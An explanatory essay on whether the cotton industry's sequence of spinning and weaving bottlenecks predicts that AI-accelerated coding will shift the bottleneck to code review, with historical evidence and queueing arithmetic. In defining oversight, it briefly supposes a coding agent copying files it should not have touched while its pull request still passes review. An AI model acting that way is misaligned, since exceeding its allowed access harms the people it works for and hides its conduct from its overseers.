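# When AI speeds up one stage of work: what the cotton industry's spinning shortage can and cannot predict about the next bottleneck

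## The cotton story and the prediction drawn from it

Between about 1760 and 1840, the British cotton industry moved from hand work in cottages to machine work in mills. In a popular account, a series of shortages drove the change. A faster way of weaving left weavers short of yarn, so inventors developed spinning machines. These made more yarn than the weavers could use, so inventors mechanised weaving. Some software engineers now apply the same account to artificial intelligence. AI systems produce code, drafts and analyses quickly, but people still check much of the output. If the cotton pattern holds, work should pile up at the checking stage, and the next inventions should speed up checking.

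### Making cotton cloth by hand

Raw cotton became cloth in five stages, where a stage is a step whose output the next step uses. In carding, a worker brushed the fibre between two wire-toothed hand brushes, called cards, and stripped it off in short fleecy rolls. In roving, a spinner held a roll to the spindle of a wheel, turned the wheel with one hand and drew the cotton out with the other to make a thick, lightly twisted thread. In spinning, she repeated the motion but drew the thread finer and twisted it much harder. Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835), an early and admiring history of the trade, stressed that each spinner could make only one thread at a time on the wheel.

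Weaving came next. The weaver stretched the warp, the lengthwise threads, between two rollers on the loom, parted alternate threads with a treadle, and passed a shuttle carrying the weft, the crosswise thread, through the gap. In finishing, workers bleached and pressed the cloth, then dyed or printed it. Most British "cotton" of the period was fustian, which had a linen warp and a cotton weft. *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*, a university lecture by the economic historian John Munro (2012), explains that the warp was linen because cotton yarn from a European spinning wheel was too weak to bear the strain of the loom.

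A single household often did several of these jobs. In the textile trades generally, children washed and carded the fibre, women spun and men wove, according to Mark Cartwright's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*. Much of the work ran on the putting-out system. As Macmillan's *Technological Innovations and Early Factories* describes it, a merchant lent raw materials to cottage workers, who processed them at home and returned the finished goods. In cotton, Munro adds, the master weaver usually handed the fibre out to the spinners.

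Spinning required far more workers than weaving. Munro estimates five spinners for each weaver, and CCCOnline's *Textile Manufacturing* gives a range of four to eight. Hand spinning was therefore a major employer of women. In the few decades after about 1770, machines replaced textile work that had employed 8% of the British population, according to Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology*.

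### What the machines did

On older looms, the weaver threw the shuttle across by hand, and wide cloth needed two people. For his flying shuttle, patented in 1733, John Kay lengthened the shuttle's track and tied strings from both ends of the track to a peg, so that one weaver could send the shuttle either way with a small tug. Baines thought this let a weaver make nearly twice as much cloth.

James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny in about 1764. One wheel turned a row of spindles, eight at first and later a hundred or more, while a moving carriage drew the cotton out. The jenny was cheap, hand-powered and small enough to fit in a cottage. Its yarn was soft and suitable only for weft.

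Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769. Its rollers did the work of the spinner's fingers and made thread firm enough to serve as warp, so British weavers could now make cloth entirely of cotton. The frame was too heavy for a cottage and needed more power than a person could supply by hand, so Arkwright put it in mills, powered first by horses and then, at Cromford in Derbyshire, by a water wheel.

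Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined Arkwright's rollers with the jenny's moving carriage and spun fine, strong yarn suitable for both warp and weft. According to Munro, spinning a hundred pounds of cotton yarn took an Indian hand spinner more than 50,000 hours. It took about 2,000 hours on the first mule and about 300 on a water-powered mule of 1800.

The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785, used water and later steam power to weave cloth. The early version was jerky and tended to snap the warp threads, and other inventors spent decades improving it.

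### The story as its tellers give it

College textbooks cover the whole sequence in a few sentences. According to Macmillan's *Roots of Industrialization*, Kay's shuttle let weavers outpace spinners, the resulting shortage of thread "propelled" the invention of the jenny, and the larger output of yarn then "stimulated" the mechanisation of weaving.

Baines told the story at more length, and in his account yarn was already scarce before cotton weavers took up the shuttle. Later versions tend to drop this detail. The weaver's family could not spin enough weft for him, so he went round the neighbourhood collecting it, and the sellers could charge what they liked. Baines took his details from two earlier writers, Richard Guest and John Aikin. Guest described weavers who walked three or four miles in a morning and called on five or six spinners to get enough weft for the rest of the day. A weaver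 in a hurry brought the spinner a ribbon or a gown to speed up the work. Aikin reported that weavers sometimes paid the spinner more for weft than their own employers allowed them for it, and did not complain, for fear that their looms would stand idle. In this telling, Kay's shuttle made an existing shortage worse. The demand for yarn then "set other wits on contriving a substitute" for the one-thread wheel.

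The shortage then shifted from yarn to weavers. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, people bought more of it, and manufacturers needed more weavers, whose wages rose, as the IMF (2025) recounts in an article on technology and work. Edmund Cartwright's brother, a cotton manufacturer, complained of the new imbalance, and according to Munro's lecture, Cartwright, a clergyman, invented the power loom in response.

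Some accounts extend the alternation further. Mark Cartwright describes the American cotton gin of 1794, which separated seeds from fibre, as a response to the mills' demand for raw cotton. He then writes that Richard Roberts's iron loom of 1822 wove so fast that spinners again fell behind, which limited the loom's sales. In 1825 Roberts produced a nearly automatic spinning mule to supply the loom with yarn. Historians dispute parts of the sequence, above all the link between the shuttle and the jenny.

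### The same terms in a software team

A software team can illustrate the terms needed to apply the cotton story to AI. Its members write changes to a program and submit each as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague examines before the team merges it into the shared code. Suppose the team can write ten pull requests a week and examine twelve. Writing is then the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole chain. The team's throughput, the finished and accepted work it delivers in a given time, is at most ten changes a week.

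Now an AI tool raises writing to thirty pull requests a week, but the team still examines twelve. Throughput rises by a fifth although writing has tripled, and eighteen pull requests join the queue every week. Doubling the writing speed from there would only lengthen the queue. An essay on AI and management, *Finally we have created the silver bullet*, says that faster production behind a bottleneck does not raise output and might lower it.

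Verification, or checking, means using any method to establish whether work is correct and fit for its purpose. A team might run automated tests, try the change on sample data or prove a property of the code mathematically. Review is verification in which someone reads the work before the team accepts it. In this report, the reader is a person unless the review is called AI review. Oversight is continuing supervision of an AI system's conduct, with the power to correct or stop it. An engineer exercises oversight by watching a coding agent work on the company's servers, with the ability to cut off its access. A pull request may pass review even though the agent that wrote it also copied files it should not have touched.

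In daily work the categories overlap. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports research by Annie Vella on how 158 professional software engineers use AI. The engineers described a shift from creating towards verifying, though this verifying differed from ordinary reviewing and testing. Vella calls it "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it when it is wrong. This work is partly verification and partly oversight, so reading pull requests faster would relieve only some of it.

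### Ronacher's version

The software engineer Armin Ronacher made the comparison with cotton in February 2026. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) argues that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, even if reviews often sat waiting, and that AI has reversed this. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source project that had more than 2,500 open pull requests at the time. When work comes in faster than a team can handle it, a larger queue only postpones the overflow. The backlog also does damage of its own, because the code changes, old pull requests no longer fit it, and their authors lose interest.

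Ronacher takes the textile history from Mark Cartwright's article and draws one rule from it, that removing a bottleneck brought innovation "downstream". Faster weaving made yarn the constraint, faster spinning required better fibre, and eventually the cotton supply had to grow too. "Downstream" is the wrong word for the first step, because spinning comes before weaving. The weavers ran short of yarn, whereas code reviewers, who come after the writer, have too much code to review. Ronacher's rule works only if it means that the pressure moves to another part of the chain, in either direction.

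Ronacher sees two ways to respond. One is to limit incoming work. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust, and the maintainers take breaks from accepting outside work. The other is to let the speed keep rising and ask what else must speed up. Here he departs from the cotton pattern, because he doubts that anyone can really automate review. He does expect machines to do plenty of it. He thinks a machine that writes code should review it at the same time, so whatever reaches a person will already have passed the most critical review a machine can give. The person must still understand the code and answer for it, since in his view machines cannot be accountable.

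Ronacher also notes in the essay that under the factory system the individual weaver was no longer responsible for a bad piece of cloth. The factory as a whole took responsibility and replaced the piece. He suspects that software may be going the same way, towards code that takes little effort to produce and gets thrown away, with responsibility held higher up. He is uneasy about this and admits that he does not know how responsibility would move. If he is right about accountability, better automated review would not be enough to relieve the bottleneck. Companies and courts would also have to settle who answers for code that nobody has read closely, and the spinning machines offer no precedent for that.

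Other engineers describe the same shift without the cotton history. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports from Google's Office of the CTO that the constraint on shipping software moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says the hard part is "deciding whether to trust it", and Beck, in *Party of one for code review*, finds that AI writes code faster than any human reviewer can read it. These accounts come from people who do the work, but measured review delays are a better guide to the size of the problem.

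Textile history can also support a different prediction. *AI and Productivity* (Silberzahn, 2026) draws on the economist James Bessen's study of the power-loom mills at Lowell, Massachusetts. In 1842 managers there gave each worker a third loom and expected output to rise accordingly. But the workers' main job had become watching for broken threads and flaws, and they couldn't keep up with three looms. The mills slowed the machines by 15% and spent a year retraining people before three looms could run at full speed. Checking was the bottleneck at Lowell, as it is in Ronacher's essay, and training relieved it.

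### Three claims and what would count against them

The prediction people draw from cotton combines three claims: speeding up one stage makes a neighbouring stage the bottleneck, the bottleneck attracts invention, and the sequence then repeats. Each can be true without the others. A queue may form at review and a company may respond by hiring more reviewers, so the bottleneck moves but no invention follows. Many inventors may work on a bottleneck that existed before any stage sped up. Advances may also occur in one stage after another for decades by chance, which would look like the cotton sequence even if no shortage had prompted any of them.

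The claim that the bottleneck moves to the adjacent stage would fail in cotton if weavers took up the flying shuttle and yarn stayed as plentiful and cheap as before. In software, it would fail if AI tripled the writing of code and the number of sound, accepted changes also tripled, with no growth in the queue or in the hours spent on review. It would also fail if throughput stalled while reviewers sat idle, because the limit was at a more distant stage, such as deciding what to build. The claim is harder to judge when the bottleneck existed before the speed-up. Baines's weavers were short of weft before they had the shuttle. Ronacher says that writing code used to be the slow part, but he concludes that he "was the bottleneck all along" because he always had to answer for the code. In such cases, speeding up one stage makes an existing constraint worse or easier to see.

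The claim that a bottleneck attracts invention depends partly on dates, because a spinning machine designed before yarn ran short cannot be a response to the shortage. The claim would also be weaker if a shortage lasted for years and inventors gave it no more attention than the other stages, while everyone else coped by limiting the inflow, as Pi does, or by accepting worse work. Inventions can be evidence of attention even if they fail. Baines lists six spinning wheels, invented between 1761 and 1767, whose models the Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures, and Commerce kept in its collection. The society also paid £544 12s. in premiums between 1754 and 1783 for improvements to textile machines, including spinning wheels. None of the six wheels succeeded, but they are some evidence that people were working on the problem, and that they could work on it for years and fail.

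One round of shortage and relief would not show that the pattern repeats. In cotton, the claim that it repeats would fail if hand weavers and foreign buyers had absorbed the extra yarn without strain, because there would have been no weaving bottleneck for the power loom to relieve. With AI, it would fail if better tools cleared the review queue and no other stage then held the work back. It would also fail if checking remained the bottleneck however good the tools became, because somebody still had to take responsibility for the result.

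## What the evidence says about the yarn shortage

Yarn was scarce in part of Lancashire when James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, but the flying shuttle, which supposedly caused the shortage, had little to do with it. Most of the county's cotton weavers did not yet have the shuttle when the jenny appeared. Few used it before the mid-1760s, and contemporaries gave the jenny various dates between 1764 and 1767. In 1822 Hargreaves's daughter remembered the date as about 1766.

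### The shuttle in the cotton trade

The shuttle saved the most labour on wide cloth, where it removed the need for a second weaver. But most Lancashire cottons were less than a yard and a quarter wide, and one person could already weave them. Patrick O'Brien's undated draft, *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, estimates that the shuttle raised output by 30% for weavers of broadcloth and by 10% to 17% for weavers of narrower or fancier cloth. Baines had thought the gain was nearly 100%. According to *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, by O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, Kay himself described the shuttle's limited effect on narrow goods in a submission to the Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures, and Commerce.

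The shuttle's 10% to 17% gain in weavers' output would not have caused a general shortage of yarn. Guest, one of the writers Baines relied on, estimated that in 1760 one weaver needed three adults to prepare and spin his weft. If the shuttle had doubled his output, he would have needed three more, but with a gain of 17% he needed only about half of another adult's work.

O'Brien thinks cotton weavers began to adopt the flying shuttle around 1750, which would leave some years for a yarn shortage to build up before the spinning jenny. Even then, he argues, the shuttle was attractive for narrow cloth more because it made the fabric smoother than because it made the weaver faster. He credits Thomas Ellison's *The Cotton Trade of Great Britain* (1886) with explicitly linking the shuttle to the spinning machines, a century and a half after Kay's patent. William Radcliffe had written in 1828 that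 the shuttle left each weaver needing the yarn of five to eight spinners. But Radcliffe had invented a power loom, and the historian Barbara Hahn points out in *A Myth of Machines* that his history also advertised it.

Inventors were also trying to spin by machine well before cotton weavers had the shuttle. In 1738 Lewis Paul patented a machine, built with John Wyatt, that used rollers in place of the spinner's fingers. Hardly anyone except weavers of bays, a woollen cloth, was using Kay's shuttle then, so Paul cannot have been responding to a shortage of cotton yarn caused by the shuttle. By 1757, when John Dyer's poem *The Fleece* mentioned Paul's machine, it was spinning cotton. Kay himself had built a machine to spin and dress worsted, a smooth yarn of long combed wool, three years before he patented the shuttle.

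Arkwright's water frame of 1769 drew on Paul's rollers, an idea from the 1730s. O'Brien lists several mechanics who worked on the idea, on and off, in the three decades between. Of the two major spinning machines of the 1760s, therefore, only the jenny could have begun as a response to a shortage in that decade.

### Why spinners were scarce around Blackburn

From the late 1740s the Lancashire cotton trade grew quickly. It sold more cloth at home, in the North American colonies and in West Africa, where merchants exchanged cloth for enslaved people. Making more cloth required more yarn, whatever kind of shuttle the weavers used.

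The yarn was also getting finer, because customers wanted lighter fabrics. Lancashire manufacturers measured fineness by the count, the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound of yarn. In the surviving records of six manufacturers, the average count of cotton weft rose from about 7 in the late seventeenth century to more than 15 in the late 1760s. Each pound of cotton therefore made roughly twice the length of thread, and spinning it took more time and skill. Around 1752, a spinner earned 11 pence for spinning a pound to a count of 12, and 27 pence for a count of 24.

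Pay also rose for yarn of the same fineness. Each step up in count added 0.75d to the rate per pound in the 1680s, about 1d by the early 1750s and 1.25d by 1769. No continuous record of Lancashire cotton spinners' wages survives, so these rates come from single dates, and a good or bad year could have affected any of them.

Women who could spin cotton could also find work in other textile trades. Worsted manufacturers around Halifax in Yorkshire needed about four spinners for every weaver, and they sent wool as far as fifty miles, into Lancashire and Cheshire, to be spun. The sailcloth makers of Warrington, who by 1756 were filling nearly a third of the navy's orders, needed spinners of flax and hemp.

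Nobody at the time mapped who spun which fibre, so historians infer it from court records, mainly convictions of spinners for giving short measure or keeping back wool, and from a few local lists. A 1767 census of Catholics in two townships next to Oswaldtwistle, the village where Hargreaves lived, recorded nine women who spun worsted and three who spun cotton. Three of the worsted spinners were married to men who wove cotton checks.

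Most cotton manufacturers could easily get round the yarn shortage. Linen yarn from Ireland and the Baltic cost about half as much as cotton yarn, or less, so makers of checks and stripes could use more linen and less cotton. Samuel Touchet, a Manchester merchant and check maker, said in 1750 that the high price of cotton had forced the trade to do this. One fabric that used to be all cotton in one direction was by then no more than a quarter cotton. Scraps of cloth left with abandoned babies at the London Foundling Hospital, and kept in its records, support his account. Microscopic examination shows that most of the mixed checks and stripes from around 1760 contain more linen than cotton.

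Makers of Blackburn greys could not do the same. These were plain, unbleached cloths that London printers covered with coloured patterns. Linen takes dye badly, so the weavers used equal amounts of linen and cotton, with a thick, fluffy cotton weft that covered most of the thin linen warp. With less cotton, the printed pattern would have been speckled. Greys made up about 18% of the Lancashire cotton industry's output in the mid-1760s, and nearly all their weavers lived in and around Blackburn. Some heavy fustians depended similarly on their cotton weft.

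In about 1750 the manufacturers of greys and plain fustians also changed how they gave out work. They began giving the weaver raw cotton along with his linen warp, and he had to get the cotton spun. Check makers could not hand over the spinning in this way, because their yarn had to come back for bleaching or dyeing before weaving. The grey weaver received one price for the finished piece and paid for the spinning out of it. If his own family could not spin enough, he had to find help among neighbours who could earn good money from worsted. Guest's account of weavers walking miles in the morning to collect weft fits this arrangement well.

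Hargreaves wove in Oswaldtwistle, three miles from Blackburn, and probably worked on these terms. The jenny suited such a weaver. He needed only weft, so its soft yarn was no drawback. A wooden clasp drew out the cotton in place of the spinner's trained fingers, whereas other multi-spindle machines of the 1760s still needed a child's fingers on every thread. Children could work the first jenny more easily than adults, many of whom found its layout awkward. A weaver could also afford one. In the 1770s, parish officers bought two jennies for paupers, probably with about 24 spindles each, for 34s and 36s. A one-thread cotton wheel cost about 2s. With a jenny, a weaver could rely on his own children and stop bidding for his neighbours' time.

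This explanation is inferred from the machine's design and from where its inventor worked, but it accounts for the place, date and shape of the jenny, which an explanation based on the shuttle does not. It doesn't explain why worsted and sailcloth makers, who faced the same competition for spinners in the same decades, produced no comparable machine. They looked for yarn farther away instead, and by 1769 at least one Yorkshire manufacturer was buying it from Bedfordshire, 150 miles away.

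The jenny's later history in France shows how much its success depended on local conditions. It reached France in 1771 but did well there only for fine yarn. It needed long fibre and carefully made rovings, or the threads broke. Spinners in Normandy mostly bought their own cotton, much of it short, coarse fibre from the eastern Mediterranean, and spun it straight from the cards without making a roving first. No other trade competed for their labour. Makers of coarse cloth at Noyon in Picardy received forty jennies in the 1780s, and six of the machines were still working in 1789.

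### Counting inventions by stage

The history of one machine cannot show whether shortages steered textile invention in general. To find out, O'Brien and colleagues gathered information on some 2,500 people who invented, improved or promoted textile techniques between 1660 and the mid-nineteenth century. Their sources were patents, the records of official bodies and of the Society of Arts, and histories of the industry. They separated new kinds of cloth from new ways of making it, and sorted inventions by the stage of production they affected.

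O'Brien and colleagues found that inventions did not cluster around particular stages at definite times. If the cotton story were right, inventors should have turned towards spinning after the shuttle appeared, and towards weaving after the jenny and the water frame. Their paper does not print the breakdown by stage, but O'Brien's draft gives one comparison. The share of recorded textile innovations that aimed to save labour in preparing fibre or spinning yarn fell from 46% between 1720 and 1733 to 23% between 1734 and 1753, after Kay patented the shuttle.

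That halving is hard to reconcile with a rush to supply weavers who had new shuttles. It is much weaker evidence about the shortage around Blackburn, because the later period ends in 1753 and covers every kind of textile. In the 1760s people in Lancashire attempted several multi-spindle machines for cotton, and the six failed spinning wheels that Baines listed date from the same decade. In the percentages, a small adjustment also counts as much as a new machine.

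O'Brien did find another kind of cluster, around machines that already worked. Several inventors made minor changes to the shuttle in the 1740s. In the four years after Arkwright's 1775 patent for carding and spinning, 15 new spinning machines appeared, eight of them patented. In the decade after Cartwright's first designs for a power loom, inventors produced 16 improvements to it and patented eight. O'Brien concludes that a working machine attracted people who wanted to improve it or get round its patent, and did so more reliably than a shortage elsewhere in the chain. If so, success in spinning led to more spinning inventions at the time when, according to the cotton story, inventors should have been moving on to weaving.

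Patent totals suggest that textile patents rose because of something broader than a textile bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues count 34 textile patents out of 178 in England between 1725 and 1749, 236 out of 1,273 between 1775 and 1799, 458 out of 2,697 between 1800 and 1824, and 1,509 out of 7,848 between 1825 and 1849. Textile patents grew at much the same rate as patents of all kinds, and made up about 19% of the total in both the first and last of these periods. Since patenting was rising across the economy, a yarn shortage isn't needed to explain the rise in textile patents.

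Historians disagree about when the pace of invention changed. In *Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800*, Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien (1992) broke the totals down by kind of invention and placed the turning point in the 1790s. They argued that the industry had previously grown mainly because manufacturers offered a wider range of cloth to an expanding home market. In *Patent Counts and Textile Invention*, Richard Sullivan (1995) objected that his own industry-by-industry patent counts accelerated between 1760 and 1790, the period of the jenny, the water frame and the mule.

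*There Is Nothing Outside the Text*, the reply by O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt (1995), questioned whether anyone could build a sound index of invention for the period. Usable records of spending on research and development, one natural measure, are rare before 1914. Patents are a poor substitute because a simple count gives Hargreaves's patent for the jenny the same weight as Peter Vallotton's patent, from the same year, for hosiery for people with rheumatism or gout.

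This objection also weakens their own negative finding, because if the records are too patchy to date an acceleration, they are too patchy to rule out a modest turn towards spinning in the 1760s. Sullivan's earlier date fits the cotton story better than theirs, but a general acceleration does not show that inventors were moving from one stage to the next.

O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, makes a more basic objection to what historians call the challenge and response model, in which each invention creates the shortage that the next one relieves. He argues that the model fits almost any sequence of inventions because it sets no limit on the delay between a challenge and its response. The jenny, for example, came more than thirty years after Kay patented his shuttle. O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt (1998), in *The curious history and imminent demise of the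 challenge and response model*, had already predicted that the model would soon be abandoned, though textbooks still teach it. O'Brien is right about the loose version, but a version that names the shortage, the place and the date can be tested, and the one that starts with the shuttle fails that test.

### Dear labour or new ideas

The best-known rival explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen, does not depend on the flying shuttle. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argued that British labour was expensive by international standards, while capital and coal were cheap. A machine that replaced workers could therefore pay for itself in Britain but lose money in France or India, so British inventors had more reason to spend years perfecting one. On his figures, women's wages rose from a third of men's in the early seventeenth century to two thirds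 by 1750, which made hand spinning an obvious target for mechanisation.

Allen's argument offers an explanation for why the machines came from Britain. A yarn shortage alone can't explain this, because manufacturers all over Europe needed yarn. The argument also has some solid support. By the mid-eighteenth century, real wages were higher in English towns than in most of western Europe. O'Brien rejects the wage argument for cotton but agrees with Allen about the importance of cheap coal.

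There is much less evidence on spinners. Allen has six estimates of English spinning wages between 1580 and 1767, and none is for cotton in Lancashire. Most of the wider wage data describe men in the urban building trades, who were paid by the day, while women spun at home for piece rates. O'Brien and colleagues point out that textile machinery spread sooner in Lancashire and Yorkshire, where wages had traditionally been low, than in Wiltshire and East Anglia.

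The jenny does not fit the theory well. It cost no more per spindle than an ordinary wheel, so a buyer did not need unusually cheap capital to make it worthwhile. A weaver of greys whose wife and children did the spinning also paid no separate wage for that work. High British wages may have encouraged mechanisation in general, but they do not explain why a weaver near Blackburn built this machine in the 1760s.

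O'Brien prefers almost the opposite explanation. He suggests that Lancashire had plenty of poorly paid, underemployed women who could spin rough cotton weft but not warp, and could not produce much more per hour on a wheel. In his view, manufacturers wanted machines because this labour was unproductive, even though it was cheap. He admits that nobody has tested the idea. It is also hard to reconcile with the competition for spinners around Oswaldtwistle.

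It makes more sense for the water frame, which produced the strong cotton warp that hand spinners could not. Manufacturers also wanted that warp because they depended on linen yarn from Ireland, and O'Brien argues that this supply became less reliable when war disrupted shipping on the Irish Sea between 1740 and 1748 and again between 1756 and 1763. This was also a yarn shortage, but the yarn was linen and faster weaving did not cause the shortage.

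Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, doubts that shortages or prices explain the great inventions at all. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he coined the word "macroinvention" for a radical new idea that appears without clear precedent and has large economic effects. He thinks economic forces have little or no influence on when such ideas appear. His later book *The Enlightened Economy* emphasises a culture that valued practical knowledge and institutions that rewarded people who used it.

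Several facts fit Mokyr's view. Paul patented roller spinning decades before most people who needed it could use it. Kay worked on a spinning machine and then on a weaving device, which may suggest that mechanical problems interested him wherever he found them. Many eighteenth-century inventors came from outside the trades they hoped to change, so they were less likely to have met a yarn shortage in their own work. O'Brien and colleagues found that such outsiders were much more common among inventors then than in the nineteenth century, although they could not analyze this systematically because of gaps in their biographical data.

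Mokyr's account is weaker on details. He suggests that three spinning machines emerged in cotton, rather than in the much larger woollen industry, because cotton was easier to spin mechanically. But John Platt, whose family firm made textile machinery in Oldham, wrote in 1866 that such a delicate and irregular fibre was especially difficult to handle by machine. Hand spinners also found cotton harder to spin than flax or long wool. O'Brien and colleagues support Mokyr at least on strength, since they think cotton fibres withstood the strain of the machines well.

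The jenny also had precedents. It worked like an ordinary spindle wheel with more spindles, alternating between drawing the thread and winding it, as a hand spinner did. A general culture of improvement can explain why someone in Britain was likely to mechanise spinning, but we need to look at what weavers around Blackburn needed to explain why the machine was small, cheap, made for weft and usable by a weaver's children.

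### What happened when yarn became cheap

The jenny soon caused a shortage of its own at the stages before spinning. It sped up the final spinning, but workers still carded the cotton and made the rovings by hand. They also had to work more carefully, because a badly made roving broke on the machine. According to John Holker, a Lancashire exile who became an inspector of manufactures in France, hand spinning in Lancashire in 1755 needed one person to card and rove for every three final spinners. In a Barcelona workshop with 36-spindle jennies in 1786, there were five carders and rovers for every four spinners. Their share of the cost of making yarn also rose, from 33% in Holker's Lancashire to 43% in a French jenny workshop of 1779.

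Workshop owners then brought in hand-powered carding machines and large jennies for making rovings. This is the clearest case in the cotton industry of one stage speeding up, the stage next to it becoming the bottleneck, and machinery following. Some of the invention came before the shortage, though. Paul had patented a carding machine in 1748, and Hargreaves had found a way to double a carder's output before he built the jenny.

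Spinning capacity grew very fast. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that Lancashire had about 8,000 jennies. Two thirds of them stood singly in weavers' homes and had up to 30 spindles each, and the rest averaged 74. That comes to as many as 350,000 spindles, not counting water frames or mules. The merchant Patrick Colquhoun reported more than 20,000 jennies in 1788, but he was a paid lobbyist for manufacturers who wanted the industry to look large.

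In 1784, while this yarn was coming onto the market, Edmund Cartwright shared a dining room at Matlock with some Manchester manufacturers. O'Brien repeats the story from a memoir by Cartwright's daughter. One of the manufacturers worried that Arkwright's machines would soon make more yarn than British weavers could use, and that foreigners would buy the surplus and weave it more cheaply. Cartwright answered that someone should mechanise weaving too, but the manufacturers told him it was impossible. He pointed to an automaton that played chess, went home to build a model, and took out his first patent in April 1785.

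If the memoir is accurate, an expected imbalance between spinning and weaving prompted Cartwright's invention. Neither Kay nor Hargreaves left comparable testimony about a motive. But the memoir is a family's account, written long after the event, and the surplus that worried the manufacturers had not yet appeared. Mechanised weaving was also older than the story suggests. In 1765, before the spinning machines had changed anything, a Manchester factory had run mechanical Dutch-type ribbon looms. Cartwright said he had never seen a weaving machine at work and had started from first principles.

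Cartwright's loom did not relieve the bottleneck in weaving for a long time. He nearly went bankrupt trying to build a business on it. In the early 1790s he agreed to supply 400 looms to the Grimshaw brothers' mill near Manchester, but the mill burned down when only 24 were in place, and a local newspaper suspected arson. O'Brien thinks improved looms were in wide and profitable use around Manchester by 1806, yet he treats weaving as commercially solved only in 1822, 37 years after Cartwright's patent, with Roberts's iron-framed loom.

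Meanwhile, the number of cotton hand weavers in Great Britain tripled between 1795 and 1833, according to Hahn. In 1829 there were still four of them for every worker on a power loom. O'Brien guesses that the power loom raised a worker's output about fourfold on simple cloth. At that rate, hand weavers still made perhaps half the country's cotton cloth in 1829, 44 years after the power loom was patented. Hahn adds that power looms were running in New England factories by 1815, so the lack of a workable machine cannot fully explain Britain's slow adoption. For decades, many British manufacturers met the demand for cloth by hiring hand weavers instead.

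### The three claims in cotton

The shuttle did not cause the yarn shortage, because it came into use too late and raised output too little on narrow cotton cloth. Yarn ran short around Blackburn because the trade was growing, the thread was getting finer, and other industries wanted the same spinners. Speeding up one stage did make its neighbour the bottleneck in two later cases. After the jenny was introduced, carding and roving needed a larger share of the workers, and after the spinning machines as a group came into use, manufacturers needed three times as many hand weavers.

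The claim that a bottleneck attracts invention has moderate support. The jenny looks like a weaver's response to a local shortage, and Cartwright's daughter described the power loom as a response to an expected one. But roller spinning was invented decades before the shortage, and the worsted and sailcloth trades had the same shortage of spinners without producing a machine. Manufacturers usually had easier remedies to try first, such as using more linen, sending the work further away, or making the weaver responsible for the spinning. Those remedies did not help Hargreaves where he worked, which may be why the shortage led to a machine there.

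Cotton gives the least support to the claim that the sequence repeats. The pressure did move from spinning, back to carding and roving and forward to weaving. Carding machines followed within a few years, but for some forty years the industry met the weaving shortage mostly by adding weavers. Someone in 1785 would have been right to predict that weaving would be the next bottleneck, but wrong to predict that the power loom would soon relieve it.

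## How speeding up one stage moves the bottleneck

Forecasting the next bottleneck starts with the capacity of each stage. A software team that writes ten pull requests a week and can review twelve finishes ten, because the slower stage limits output. If an AI tool doubles writing to twenty a week, output rises only to twelve, and after a year more than 400 pull requests are waiting for review.

Under this minimum rule, speeding up one stage can raise output only to the capacity of the next slowest stage. If the team had instead been able to write twelve and review ten, review would already have been the bottleneck, and the tool would have lengthened the review queue without raising output.

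The next bottleneck does not have to be an adjacent stage. Suppose the team's managers can decide on only eleven worthwhile changes a week. Faster writing then raises output only to eleven changes a week, and the reviewers still have time to spare. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a similar example, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In cotton, the pressure moved to adjacent stages because those stages had little spare capacity.

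### When the same people do both jobs

The minimum rule assumes that writers only write and reviewers only review. In many teams the same engineers do both, so the hours they save on writing can go into reviewing. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer designer Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about the limits of parallel computing, fits this case better. If a share p of the total effort becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here 1 − p is the effort that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the share that was sped up.

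Suppose each change takes four hours to write and six to review. If writing becomes ten times faster, a change takes 6.4 hours instead of ten, and the team works about 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing were instant, review would still take six hours, so faster writing alone can't make the team more than about 1.67 times as fast.

The two rules give different weekly totals for the same tool. The team's writers have 40 hours a week, enough to write ten changes without the tool, and its reviewers have 72, enough to review twelve. If everyone keeps to one job, the tenfold speed-up in writing raises output to twelve. If they share all 112 hours, the team can finish 17.5 changes, with seven hours of writing and 105 of review, and no queue has to form. But review now takes nearly all the time spent on a change, so making writing another ten times faster would add only about one change a week.

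*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over the soldering of motor cables in a motor factory, a task that had taken up about half of one production stage. The robot failed twice in more than five hours, and the repairs took 94 seconds in total. The researchers estimated that it raised the stage's output by 81% to 99%. But the stage accounted for only about a tenth of the 3,197 seconds it takes to make a motor, so they estimated that the output of the whole process rose by about 5%. That estimate is based on the total time for all the steps, so it assumes that workers use the saved time elsewhere. If each worker stayed at a fixed station, faster soldering would raise output only if soldering had been the slowest station.

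### Delay grows before capacity runs out

Weekly averages do not show how long pull requests wait for review. Requests arrive unevenly, so the reviewers may have nothing to do on Monday and six changes to review on Thursday. They cannot save Monday's idle hours for Thursday. They soon catch up if they have plenty of spare capacity, but when they have little, the next batch arrives before they have cleared the last one.

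In the simplest model of a random queue, a change spends an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks waiting and under review, with both rates measured per week. If a team can review twelve changes a week and ten arrive, that is half a week. If 11.5 arrive, it is two weeks. A 15% rise in arrivals has quadrupled the delay and raised the average number of open pull requests from five to 23. The team is still finishing more work than before, so a manager who counted only finished changes would not notice the problem.

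The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewers act as a single reviewer who takes changes in order, that nobody withdraws a change, and that conditions stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. At twelve arrivals or more, the queue never settles and the formula no longer applies.

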